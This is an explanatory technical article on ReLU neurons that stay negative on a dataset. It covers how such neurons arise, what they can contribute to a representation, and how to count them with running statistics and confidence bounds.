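# Neurons that are always negative before a ReLU: how to find them and measure what they contribute to a representation

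## What an always-negative neuron is, and what "contribution" can mean

An always-negative neuron is one whose total input is at or below zero on every example in some dataset. If the network applies a ReLU to that input, the neuron outputs zero every time, and most researchers call it dead. But its input can still vary below zero, and that variation can track something of interest, such as whether a photograph shows stripes. Whether the neuron contributes to the network's representation depends on which of at least four quantities "contribution" refers to, and these can differ widely for the same neuron.

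### Weights, bias and the ReLU

A neural network processes an example (an image, a sentence, a game screen) in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and each number in the new list comes from one neuron, or unit. A neuron has one weight for every number in the incoming list and one further constant, the bias. It multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

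z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

h₁ to h_d are the outputs of the previous layer, and the total z is the neuron's pre-activation. An activation function turns z into the neuron's output. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Kunihiko Fukushima used ReLU to extract visual features in 1969, and it became common around 2010.

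Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first outputs 1 for photographs with stripes and 0 for the rest, and the second outputs 1 for every photograph. Two units in the next layer, A and B, take these outputs as input. Unit A has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −2, so its pre-activation is −3 without stripes and −1 with them. Unit B has weights 1 and 1 and no bias, so its pre-activation is 1 without stripes and 2 with them. The ReLU leaves unit B's values unchanged but sets unit A's to 0 in both cases.

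### Why the output and the gradient are both zero

A neuron is always negative on a dataset D if its pre-activation z(x) is at most 0 for every example x in D. The name is slightly loose because z(x) can be exactly zero. The ReLU outputs max(0, z(x)), so the neuron's output is zero on every example in D.

The consequence for training takes one more step. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, by moving each weight a little against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For one example, the gradient of an incoming weight w_k is a product of three factors:

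(change in loss per change in the unit's output) × (slope of the ReLU at z) × h_k

The slope of the ReLU is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. For an always-negative unit, the middle factor of the product is therefore zero on every example, so the sum over the dataset is zero. The same is true for the bias, where the last factor is 1 instead of h_k.

The ReLU has a corner at z = 0, so its slope is undefined there. In *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, Steinwart (2019) gives the derivation for the simplest network, with one input and one hidden layer, and lets the slope at the corner be any value between 0 and 1. If the value is above 0, a unit that just touches zero on some example can still get a gradient. PyTorch and TensorFlow both use 0, so the unit gets no gradient from that example.

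Steinwart also covers the outgoing weight, by which the next layer multiplies this unit's output. The weight's gradient is proportional to that output, so it is zero too. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for a network's inputs. If an input coordinate is never active in training, more data from the same range cannot teach the network what to do with it. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) points out that the ReLU's zero derivative also blocks the gradient to the previous layer, so the neurons there get no correction through this unit, although they may get one through other units in the same layer.

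### Negative on which data, and for how long

Whether a neuron is always negative depends on the dataset as well as the neuron. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) calls such neurons "dead on X_S", where X_S is the sample, and treats a high proportion of them as a possible sign that the sample is unrepresentative. Adding examples can only shorten the list of always-negative neurons, because any new example might produce a pre-activation above zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. Narrowing the dataset can lengthen the list considerably. In one layer that *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examines, between 51 and 79 percent of the neurons are dead for some image classes and alive for others.

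So "never positive on this data" is an observation, and it is easy to mistake it for either of two stronger claims.

One meaning of "always negative" is that the unit's pre-activation cannot be positive on any permitted input, for instance on any image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Such a unit is called stably inactive. Showing this usually requires a proof that covers infinitely many inputs, which running examples through the network does not provide. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses pre-activations on a sampled batch to pick out candidates and rigorous bounds to determine which are stable. Running examples is enough when they cover every permitted input. *A Piecewise-Linear Activation Function for Implicit Neural Representations* (Hekal, Kim and Rocha Neto, 2026) studies networks that store a single picture as a function from pixel position to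 colour. The pixel grid is both the training set and the whole input domain, so finding each unit's smallest and largest pre-activation over the grid proves whether it is stably inactive. The scan must cover the full grid because a unit that is inactive on one part may be active elsewhere.

The other stronger claim is that the unit will not recover in further training. The zero gradient makes this plausible but does not guarantee it, because z depends on the previous layer's outputs as well as on the unit's own weights. Those outputs change as earlier layers train, and may raise z above zero even if the unit's weights stay fixed. The unit's weights may also change. Hekal and colleagues note that Adam, a widely used optimiser, updates weights using running averages of past gradients, so it keeps changing a unit's weights for a while after the gradient has vanished. Penalties applied directly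 to the weights can also change them, because the gradients of these penalties do not pass through the ReLU. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes a penalty that pushes a layer's weight vectors towards being perpendicular to each other, which can reactivate some dead units.

How well a unit's silence on one batch predicts whether it will matter later seems to depend on the layer and the stage of training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) followed a six-layer language model with ReLU units. In the last layer, 12.5 percent of the units output zero throughout the first training batch, and units amounting to 12.2 percent of the layer later turned on. In the first layer, 3 percent started out unused and almost none of them turned on. Across the four lower layers, most of the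 units silent on the first batch were still unused at the end of training, but in the two upper layers most had turned on. By step 50,000 of a million, silence on one batch was strong evidence that the model could do without the unit. At that point, Wild and Anderson took the units that were silent on a single batch of 8,192 tokens, about 30 percent of the total, and forced them to zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not measurably change, whereas masking the same fraction at random made performance collapse.

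Papers define inactive and dead units differently. Steinwart calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the data, and dead if the gradients of its incoming weight and bias also vanish on every subsample. If the ReLU's slope at zero is taken to be 0, the two terms describe the same units. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the whole training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays so. A dormant unit may still fire, but its average output is very small compared with that of the other units in its layer. Counts of dead units are comparable only if they use the same dataset and definition.

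### How a concept can show below zero

In this field, a concept is a labelled property that each example has or lacks, such as a class, a colour or the presence of stripes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) represents a concept with two sets of examples, one with the property and one without, and collects a layer's values for each set. The simplest comparison is the concept gap, which is a unit's mean value on examples with the concept minus its mean on examples without it.

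For unit A, the gap before the ReLU is −1 − (−3) = 2. Stripes raise the total by 2, but it would have to rise by more than 3 for the output to be above 0. After the ReLU, the gap is 0 − 0 = 0, so unit A's output carries no information about whether the photograph had stripes.

The usual tool for a whole layer is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the label from the layer's values while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and placed probes before and after every activation function in a small digit-recognition network. Comparing those two positions matters here because a probe on unit A's pre-activation can classify every photograph correctly with a threshold at −2, while a probe on its output receives only zeros and can do no better than guessing.

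A probe can read a concept from a layer even when the concept accounts for little of what the layer does. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this in a simulation with two known underlying factors. Linear readout recovered the factors almost perfectly from a trained network, and also from an untrained, random network once that network had about 100 units. The factors explained over 99 percent of the variance in the trained network's features (with a strong penalty on large weights), but only about 20 percent in the random network's. An always-negative unit may therefore well pass a probe test, but the size of its concept gap relative to the rest of the layer needs a separate measurement.

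### Four things "contribution" can mean

An always-negative unit's **contribution to the layer's output** is exactly zero on the dataset that defines it as always negative, so deleting the unit changes none of the network's answers on that data. Hekal and colleagues removed such units, 41.6 percent of the total, from ReLU networks that stored 24 photographs, and the reconstructions stayed identical up to rounding. A network can still work well when many of its units are silent. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) reports an agent that scored +18.8 in the video game Pong, on a scale from −21 to +21, with only three of the 64 units in its first trained layer still alive.

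An always-negative neuron can contribute a lot to the pre-activations. Unit A has a concept gap of 2 and unit B a gap of 1, so an analyst who measures before the ReLU would rank unit A, the silent one, as the stronger detector of stripes. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025) suggests that differences below zero can also matter to a task. In one experiment, small digit classifiers with an ordinary linear output layer averaged 96.62 percent accuracy, while those with a further ReLU on the ten class scores averaged 56.31 percent. The added ReLU sets every negative score to zero, which erases the order among them. However, these networks were trained separately, and the drop does not measure what any particular silent unit held.

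Contribution can mean what later layers would get if the unit were open, that is, if its ReLU were replaced by the identity so that negative values pass through. If the next layer multiplies unit A's output by a weight u, it would then get −3u or −u instead of 0. The difference of 2u between these values corresponds to the stripes. The rest is a shift that was absent when the later layers were trained. The value of u is also left over from earlier, because its gradient has been zero for as long as the unit has been silent. The effect of opening a unit therefore describes an altered network that was never trained in that form.

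Many current language models use GELU or SiLU, smooth activation functions that, unlike ReLU, let negative pre-activations through in reduced form. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected 2 percent of the neurons in each targeted layer, choosing those whose pre-activations had an unusual distribution, and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. This doubled the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The later weights in those models had learned to use the negative values. Weights after a dead ReLU unit cannot learn this, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero before they reach those weights.

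**Indirect contribution through normalisation.** A silent unit can affect the next layer if the network rescales a layer's weighted sums jointly before the ReLU, for example by dividing each of them by the length of the whole vector. Take a layer with one silent unit at −3 and one neighbour at 4. The length is 5 and the neighbour's rescaled value is 0.80. If a concept lifts the silent unit to −1 and leaves the neighbour at 4, the length falls to about 4.12 and the neighbour's rescaled value rises to 0.97. The concept reaches the next layer through the neighbour, even though the silent unit still outputs zero. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, show that the same coupling gives a dead unit small, non-zero gradients, so the zero-gradient argument above holds only where no such step mixes the units. Batch normalisation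 rescales each unit separately over many examples and does not mix the units when it runs with fixed statistics after training. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use "pre-activation" for the value after batch normalisation. Whichever value the term refers to, whether a unit is silent depends on the sign of the number that enters the ReLU.

### The previous layer already held the concept

A pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Subtracting the mean without the concept from the mean with it cancels the constant and leaves the same weighted sum of the previous layer's gaps. For unit A those gaps are 1 and 0, so its own gap is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2. If both were zero, unit A's gap would be zero too. Any linear probe that works on unit A's pre-activation is also a linear probe on the previous layer, using unit A's weights. The silent unit may combine a faint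 concept from many neurons into one clear number, but it cannot be the only place in the network where the concept exists.

Alain and Bengio note that a layer computed from the one before it can lose information about the input but can never add any. Losing information is not necessarily harmful. In their digit-recognition network before training, probe error fell from 8 to 2 percent across the layers. The largest improvement came at the first ReLU, where discarding the negative values made the digits easier to separate with a linear classifier.

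When the ReLU erases a concept from an always-negative unit, it therefore removes the concept only from that unit's output. Unit B still outputs 1 for plain photographs and 2 for striped ones. Many networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the concept can also bypass the ReLU. *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Residual Learning* (2024) argues that later layers with random starting weights cannot restore what a ReLU has zeroed. It also argues that residual connections preserve more of this information, though very deep residual networks may still lose everything about the input. The later layers lose the concept only if no other unit and no path around the layer carries it.

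## Why neurons become always negative

Some neurons are negative on every example from random initialization. Others fire on some examples until training pushes them below zero. If a neuron has never fired, the loss has never changed its weights, so any concept in its pre-activation comes from random weights. A neuron that became always negative later may still have weights that training shaped.

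### Negative from the random start

Write h for the list of inputs to a layer, μ for the mean of that list over the dataset, and w·h for the weighted sum of the inputs. A neuron's pre-activation then splits into two parts:

z = (w·μ + b) + w·(h − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every example. The second part, the signal, differs between examples and averages zero. A neuron is always negative when its shift is so far below zero that adding even the largest signal leaves the total negative. Suppose half the photographs in the striped-photograph example have stripes. Unit A's mean inputs are then 0.5 and 1, so its shift is 2 × 0.5 − 1 − 2 = −2. Its signal is +1 with stripes and −1 without, which accounts for the entire concept gap of 2.

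Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used this split in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* to calculate how many units start out dead. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to approximate another model's internal values as a sum of a few learned vectors. In their setup, each hidden unit starts with a random weight vector of length 1, and all biases start at zero. The derivation has four steps.

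1. The weighted sum of a fixed list of d numbers, with random weights of this kind, is approximately normal with mean zero. Its standard deviation is the length of the list divided by √d. Across units, the shift therefore has standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean input.
2. By the same rule, the signal has standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, where ‖σ‖ is the square root of the inputs' total variance.
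3. A unit with shift −t fires if the signal exceeds t on at least one of N examples. The cut-off is the t at which the expected number of such examples is exactly one. This gives t = C‖σ‖/√d with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a.
4. The dead fraction is the fraction of units with a shift below −t. Since √d cancels, it depends only on C and on the ratio ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, which is the offset:

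dead fraction = Φ(−C / offset)

This definition gives C = 3.72 for 10,000 examples and 4.26 for 100,000. Another natural choice is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 3.85 for N = 10,000. The table uses C = 3.85 and offsets that Norton measured on activations of the language model GPT-2 and on the outputs of random, untrained encoders shown Atari game screens.

| Inputs to the layer | Offset | Predicted dead at the start |
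|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 activations | 0.904 | 0.001% |
| Space Invaders screens, encoded | 1.34 | 0.2% |
| Breakout screens, encoded | 2.90 | 9% |
| Pong screens, encoded | 27.54 | 44% |

With C = 3.72 the first figure would be 0.002 percent and the last 45 percent, so the choice of C matters little here.

The formula never gives more than 50 percent. At a very large offset, the examples are so close together compared with their distance from zero that they act like a single example, and a random unit is as likely to be positive on it as negative. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) uses the same probability of one-half to study when a whole network starts dead. In a network with k layers of n units, all the units in a layer are negative on a given example with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the example gets through every layer with probability (1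 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. This is a lower bound on the chance that the network starts alive, because one surviving example is enough. The paper also proves an upper bound, (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1), which falls to zero as layers are added at a fixed width. This confirmed an earlier argument by Lu and colleagues that very deep networks of fixed width almost always start dead. With 4 units in each of 10 layers, the lower bound is only 52 percent, but with 64 units per layer it is almost 100 percent. In networks of ordinary width, the practical concern is therefore that individual units die.

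### How well the formula fits

Simon, Adams and Zou first tested the formula on artificial inputs whose offset they could set, and the dead fraction followed the curve closely. Across 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models, they then found a Spearman correlation of 0.82 between the offset and the fraction of units dead by ReLU. This statistic compares only rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that a layer with a higher offset always had a larger fraction of dead units. The result supports the offset as a predictor, but any other formula that rises with the offset would have scored the same.

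The formula predicts the number of dead units closely for most layers but overestimates it for some. In certain layers of two protein models, 5 to 15 percent fewer units were dead than predicted. The formula assumes a normally distributed signal, whose maximum over 100,000 examples is about 4.3 standard deviations. In one of these layers, the typical maximum was 8.0 standard deviations, enough to activate many units that the formula predicts are dead. Simon, Adams and Zou therefore treat the formula as an upper bound when the signal has heavy tails.

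Before the offset was measured, every example was rescaled to a common length, because a few very long examples inflate the variance and hide a large offset. Without this step, the correlation between measured offset and dead units across the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, so layers with higher measured offsets tended to have fewer dead units.

Many of the dead units reported for sparse autoencoders have positive pre-activations on some examples. The main design in the study keeps only the k largest positive values for each example and sets the rest to zero, so a unit can be positive on many examples and still always output zero. This is how 98 percent of units could be dead at the start of training on AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model, even though negative pre-activations alone can account for only about half.

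Subtracting the mean input removes the shift. Simon, Adams and Zou did this by setting the autoencoder's starting bias to the centre of the data, after which the offset left no unit permanently negative at the start. They recommend using the geometric median as the centre, because a few extreme examples can pull the mean far from the rest of the data. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55.1 percent of units started dead without centring, 89.0 percent with the mean subtracted, and none with the geometric median subtracted. These figures include units that were dead because they did not rank in the top k.

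### Pushed below zero during training

A training update meant to lower a neuron's output on one example also changes its pre-activation on all the others. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and let δ be the rate at which the loss rises with the neuron's pre-activation on an example h. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −ηδh and the bias by −ηδ. On any other example h′, the pre-activation therefore changes by

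−ηδ(h·h′ + 1)

If the offset is large, h·h′ is close to ‖μ‖² for almost every pair of examples, so an update that lowers the neuron's pre-activation on one example lowers it by nearly the same amount on almost all the others. The bias contributes the 1, which is the same for every example whatever the offset. If a lower output would reduce the loss on most of the examples where the neuron fires, the bias can drift down over many updates until the pre-activation is negative on the remaining examples too.

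The number of inputs to a neuron also matters. Under the Adam optimiser, one update changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. Norton argues that early in training these changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up and z moves by about the learning rate times the number of inputs. At Norton's learning rate of 0.00025, and for inputs of size about 1, z would move by 0.78 for a neuron with 3,136 inputs and by 0.016 for one with 64. In Breakout agents, the layer with 3,136 inputs per unit lost a median of 75 percent of its units, and the next layer, with 64 inputs per unit, lost 27 percent. Dividing the learning rate of the first of these layers by 49 left 36 to 46 of its 64 units alive, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate. The evidence for this scaling is weaker than the evidence for the offset, because a test that Norton specified in advance failed in sparse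 autoencoders and only a version corrected afterwards agreed with the prediction.

Random variation between updates can also kill neurons, because a neuron's weights mostly stop changing once it dies. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues model this as a random walk that stops for good when it reaches zero. If the walk starts at distance w₀ from zero, the chance that it is still going after t steps is erf(w₀/√(2ηt)), where η is the learning rate and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. Quadrupling the learning rate therefore has the same effect as halving the starting distance. Under this model, every neuron eventually dies. But in their experiments the number of dead neurons rose sharply at first, then levelled off, probably because the gradients shrink once the network fits its training data.

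They tested the role of this asymmetry in a small digit-recognition network. Training on only the random part of the gradient, which does not update dead neurons, killed about as many neurons as ordinary training. Adding random noise to all the weights killed far fewer, because it could also revive dead neurons. Higher learning rates, smaller batches of examples per update and stronger penalties on large weights each killed more neurons.

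A neuron also learns more slowly as it gets closer to being always negative. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) analyses a single unit learning to match a linear target from normally distributed inputs. Near the solution, each step multiplies the error in most directions by (1 − η × firing rate), where η is the learning rate. A unit that fires on 5 percent of examples therefore needs about ten times as many steps to reduce this error by the same proportion as one that fires on 50 percent.

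Norton's experiments on GPT-2 activations distinguish units that die during training from units that are dead at the start. Norton trained sparse autoencoders on activations shifted along their mean direction, which raised the offset while keeping the overall size of the inputs fixed. After training, the median dead fraction was 0.2 percent at the original offset, 23 percent at twice that offset, 84 percent at four times and 99 percent at eight times. By the formula, with 400,000 test examples, only about 10 percent of units would be dead at the start at four times the offset and 26 percent at eight times. Norton found that most of the units dead at the end had been alive at the start, and that most were already dead by step 50.

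Raising the offset in this way also shrank the varying part of the inputs, which made the autoencoder's penalty on firing stronger relative to that part. When Norton matched the penalty to the varying part, or removed it, the dead fraction still rose overall with the offset, though not at every step. With no penalty, the dead fraction was already high at the original offset, and Norton could not explain why.

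### Subtracting the average Pong screen

Norton's largest effect came from Atari agents whose encoder, the part that turns a game screen into 3,136 numbers, kept its random starting weights. Only the later layers were trained, beginning with a layer of 64 ReLU units. In Pong, this layer's inputs have a very large offset because most of the screen is a bright, unchanging background. The random encoder passes the offset on almost unchanged because, on average, its weights treat the background and the changing parts of the screen alike.

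Norton trained agents with six different encoders on Pong, once on the original screens and once with the average screen subtracted from every screen. Subtraction lowered the offsets from 23–33 to 0.69–0.76. It also raised the number of units alive at the end from 3–6 of 64 to 59–63, where a unit counts as alive if it fired on at least 1 percent of a fixed set of screens. All the agents trained with subtraction reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none of those trained on the original screens reached it within 50 million.

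Subtracting the average also changes what the encoder sees, so Norton ran a second test that left the screens unchanged and added a fixed vector to the encoder's output. When the vector lowered the offset, 56 to 63 units ended alive, and when it raised the offset, 2 or 3 did. This makes it unlikely that the altered screens explain the result. The size of the inputs could still explain it, because it changed along with the offset in both tests and larger inputs also make each update move z further.

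On the original screens, the formula estimates that about 28 of the 64 units would be dead before training, and 58 to 61 were dead at the end. This suggests that about half the deaths happened during training, but Norton cannot determine the actual split. Each encoder had one run per setting, and Norton did not check whether the Pong agents relied on the units counted as alive. In Breakout, subtracting the average screen raised the median number of live units, counted by a rule based on average output, from 16 to 27 but did not clearly improve the scores.

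Because of the Pong result, Norton withdrew a claim from an earlier study that the number of live units measures how complex a game is. The claim was based on finding different numbers in different games. But the same game with the same encoders can end with 3 live units or 63, depending on the offset, so the ranking of the games is not evidence about their complexity. The task can still affect the number of live units. In image classifiers, harder tasks left fewer units alive with one kind of output layer, but with another kind, going from 2 classes to 32 raised the median from 10 live units to 50. Norton counts the second result as support for the earlier claim in that setting only.

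### When a class and its alternatives both end up negative

A neuron can die without the offset. Oursland's digit classifiers apply an extra ReLU to the ten class scores. After training, 33 percent of these output nodes were permanently inactive, and 53.5 percent fired on fewer than 5 percent of the images.

Oursland's explanation is that training lowers a node's score on the roughly nine in ten images that do not show the digit it stands for. Because the digits overlap in the hidden layer, this also lowers the node's score on images of the right digit, until the scores for both groups are below zero.

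The nine-to-one ratio cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss compensates for it. When the network gives every digit a probability of 10 percent, each image of another digit pushes the score down with a force of 0.1 and each image of the right digit pushes it up with a force of 0.9, so nine images of other digits balance one of the right digit. The ReLU upsets this balance by removing the push from every image on which the node is negative. A node that starts out positive mainly on the wrong digits will therefore tend to fall, and once it is negative on all the images, the loss can no longer raise it.

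Such a node may still be less negative on its own digit than on the others, which would put its concept gap below zero. Oursland did not measure this. The paper also gives inconsistent accuracy figures for these networks. The text reports 47.20 percent alongside the counts of inactive nodes, while the tables list the 56.31 percent given earlier, once for 5,000 passes through the training data and again for 50,000. A version with a bias in the last layer reached 39.94 percent. All of these figures are at least 39 points below the ordinary network's accuracy, so the networks clearly failed, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

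### What happens to the weights after death

Three things can still move a dead neuron's z after the loss has stopped changing its weights.

**Weight decay** multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step. If it also applies to the bias, the pre-activation shrinks by the same factor. The neuron stays negative and its concept gap shrinks, but the gap stays the same relative to the neuron's overall variation. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, a gap falls to 37 percent of its original size after 100,000 steps. Many training set-ups exempt the bias, so the pre-activation z moves towards the bias b. If unit A's weights halve while its bias stays at −2, its values go from −3 and −1 to −2.5 and −1.5. In these set-ups, a dead neuron with a positive bias would eventually fire again.

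The decay can be much faster if the penalty on large weights is part of the loss that Adam minimises. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, and in a dead neuron the only gradient eventually comes from the penalty. Each weight then moves towards zero by about the full learning rate per step, even if the penalty is weak. A concept could fade from such a neuron within a few thousand steps.

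**Optimiser momentum** keeps moving a neuron's weights in the same direction after its gradient vanishes. At Adam's usual settings, these extra steps add up to about nine times the last step before the gradient vanished. If the last updates lowered the neuron's pre-activations, momentum will usually lower them further. The optimiser also affects how often neurons recover. In an image classifier, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that over 99 percent of the neurons that died under Adam stayed dead, compared with about 75 percent under gradient descent with momentum. Under gradient descent, most revivals came when the learning rate dropped, and most revived neurons soon died again.

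**Changes in earlier layers** alter the inputs, which changes both the shift and the signal. When Norton let the encoder train on the original Pong screens, the number of live units first fell to between 16 and 23 and later rose to 63 or 64. The offset fell to about 0.4 during the run, but Norton did not test whether this caused the recovery. A sparse autoencoder has fixed inputs, but all its units share a bias that is subtracted from the input, and this bias can slowly learn the mean. Simon, Adams and Zou found that always-negative units recovered only in this way. At an offset of 20, the bias had moved about 90 percent of the way to the mean after 2 million steps. When they froze the bias, none of these units recovered. An ordinary layer on fixed inputs has no such shared bias.

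If a neuron has been dead from the start, its concept gap is a weighted sum of the previous layer's gaps, with essentially random weights. If the weight vector has length 1, the neuron's gap is typically about ‖g‖/√d, where g is the vector of the previous layer's d gaps, and is as likely to be negative as positive. A gap of that size is therefore not evidence of learning, so measured gaps need to be compared with those that random weights produce.

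A neuron that died in training may have learned the concept first, but a large change from its starting weights does not prove it. At a learning rate of 0.001, 50 Adam steps can move each weight by up to about 0.05. The entries of a random 768-dimensional vector of length 1 are typically about 0.036 in size, so the updates that killed the neuron could alone have replaced most of its starting weights. Checkpoints saved during training provide better evidence if they show the concept gap already growing while the neuron still fired. The gap in the finished network may still differ, because the earlier layers kept changing after the neuron's own weights stopped adjusting to them.

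## Finding always-negative neurons on a dataset

To find the always-negative neurons in a trained network, an analyst runs a dataset through it once and keeps a few running statistics for each neuron. These are easy to compute, but deciding which values to count as examples, and how far a neuron that is always negative on a sample can be expected to stay negative on other data, is harder.

### One pass through the data

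1. Fix the network's weights and choose data that resemble the inputs of interest. Norton's game-playing agents had more live units on screens from their own games than on screens from random play, so a large dataset of the wrong kind can give the wrong count.
2. Record each unit's pre-activation z, the number that enters the ReLU. The outputs would be enough to identify the silent units, but not to show how far below zero each one lies or how much it varies. Some PyTorch networks save memory by overwriting z with the output, in which case the program must copy z first.
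3. Keep a running maximum, mean, variance and firing count for each unit.
4. List every unit whose maximum is at or below zero, together with its margin.

The running numbers do not require storing past values. Let M be the maximum so far, c the firing count, m the mean and S the sum of squared deviations from the mean. M starts at minus infinity and the others at zero. When the nth value z arrives, the updates are:

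M ← max(M, z)

c ← c + 1, if z > 0

m′ = m + (z − m)/n

S ← S + (z − m)(z − m′), and then m ← m′

The standard deviation is √(S/n), and the margin of a silent unit is −M divided by the standard deviation. Computing the variance this way avoids subtracting two large, nearly equal sums, which loses precision for silent units that lie far below zero and vary little. Saving which example produced the maximum also lets the analyst look at the input that came closest to making the unit fire.

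On equal numbers of striped and plain photographs, unit A has a maximum of −1, a mean of −2, a standard deviation of 1, a firing count of zero and a margin of 1. Unit B fires on every photograph. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* lists such units separately, because a unit whose ReLU is always active is linear on that sample.

A silent unit whose pre-activation has a standard deviation of zero has no defined margin. Its pre-activation is the same for every example, so it cannot encode a concept and should be listed separately. Weight decay can produce units close to this state if it shrinks the weights but not the bias.

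An exponential moving average cannot replace the maximum, because it gradually gives older values less weight and a single early firing would fade from it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses such an average to track each unit's output during training, when old values were computed with weights that have since changed. In a finished network, all the values are equally valid.

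Norton recommends publishing any count with the counting rule, the inputs, the point in training and the offset of the layer's inputs. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* puts the threshold for a suspicious fraction of dead neurons at roughly 10 to 40 percent, but a large offset alone can take a layer past that threshold before training begins.

### Which values count as examples

A channel in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image. It is always negative only if its pre-activation is at or below zero at every position of every image, so the maximum must be taken over positions as well as images. Averaging over positions first can hide a position where the channel fires, because a channel at −1 in 99 positions and at 5 in the remaining one averages −0.94. Many convolutional layers also surround the image with zeros so that the weights fit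 at the edges. A channel that fires only at the edges may be responding to this border rather than the picture, so the position of the maximum is worth saving too.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each unit has one value per token. Programs usually add padding tokens to shorter texts so that texts of different lengths can be processed together. The count should skip padding tokens because they are not data. Including them would make a unit that fires only on padding look alive, and would distort the mean and standard deviation that the margin depends on.

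The first token of a text needs to be treated separately, because many models place a special marker there whose internal values can be very different from those of ordinary words. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that this marker accounted for most of the firings of many neurons, and left it out when they looked for neurons that respond to particular words. They also found neurons that fired only at the first few positions. The model does process those positions, so such a neuron is not always negative, but it is inactive on nearly all of the text. Counting always-negative neurons both with and without the opening positions shows how many neurons fire only there. Other neurons fired only within certain ranges of positions, so in a dataset of short texts, a neuron that fires only late in a long text would appear to be always negative.

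Dropout and batch normalisation can make the same example's z vary between passes during training. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero, while batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the current batch, so z depends on the other examples in it. To count always-negative neurons in the finished network, the program should switch both layers to evaluation mode, which turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use fixed statistics. Someone who wants to know why a unit stopped learning needs the training-mode values instead, because those determined its gradients.

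Recent language models usually use gated layers. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) train a version with ReLU in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. Each unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, applies the ReLU to one of them, the gate, and multiplies the result by the other. The pre-activation to record is the gate's sum, because the unit outputs zero whenever that sum is at or below zero. Outputs that never rise above zero don't show that a gated unit is silent, because the product can be negative when the gate's sum is positive.

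### How much silence proves

Suppose a unit fires on a fraction p of all the inputs it could receive. The chance that it stays silent on n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A unit that fired more often than this would have had less than a 5 percent chance of going unnoticed.

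| Tokens without a firing | Sample of this size | Upper limit on firing rate | One firing in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | Wild and Anderson, one batch | 0.037% | 2,700 tokens |
| 400,000 | Norton, GPT-2 activations | 0.00075% | 133,000 tokens |
| 20 million | Voita and colleagues | 0.000015% | 6.7 million tokens |

The limit holds for one unit chosen in advance, but in a whole layer some units will be silent by chance. If 1,000 units each fire on one token in 10,000, about 440 of them will be silent on a sample of 8,192 tokens and be counted as dead. A limit that holds for every silent unit at once with 95 percent confidence replaces the 3 with ln(m/0.05), where m is the number of units in the layer. Each layer of Wild and Anderson's model has 32,768 units, so this value is 13.4 and the limit at 8,192 tokens rises to 0.16 percent.

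The larger problem is that tokens from the same text are not independent. Cetin and colleagues observe that the units active on one token tend to be active on others in the same sequence. A text about cooking may activate a cooking-related unit dozens of times, but a thousand tokens about tax law may never activate it. A cautious analyst can count texts instead of tokens. Wild and Anderson's batch of 8,192 tokens consists of 16 sequences of 512 tokens, and a unit that is silent on 16 independent texts could still fire at least once in up to 17 percent of texts. The same caution applies to neighbouring positions in an image and successive screens of a game.

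Wild and Anderson's trained model shows how much the sample size can matter, and that it matters more in some layers than in others.

| Silent units | On one token | On one sequence | On one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 95.9% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| Last layer | 97.0% | 42.0% | 4.4% |

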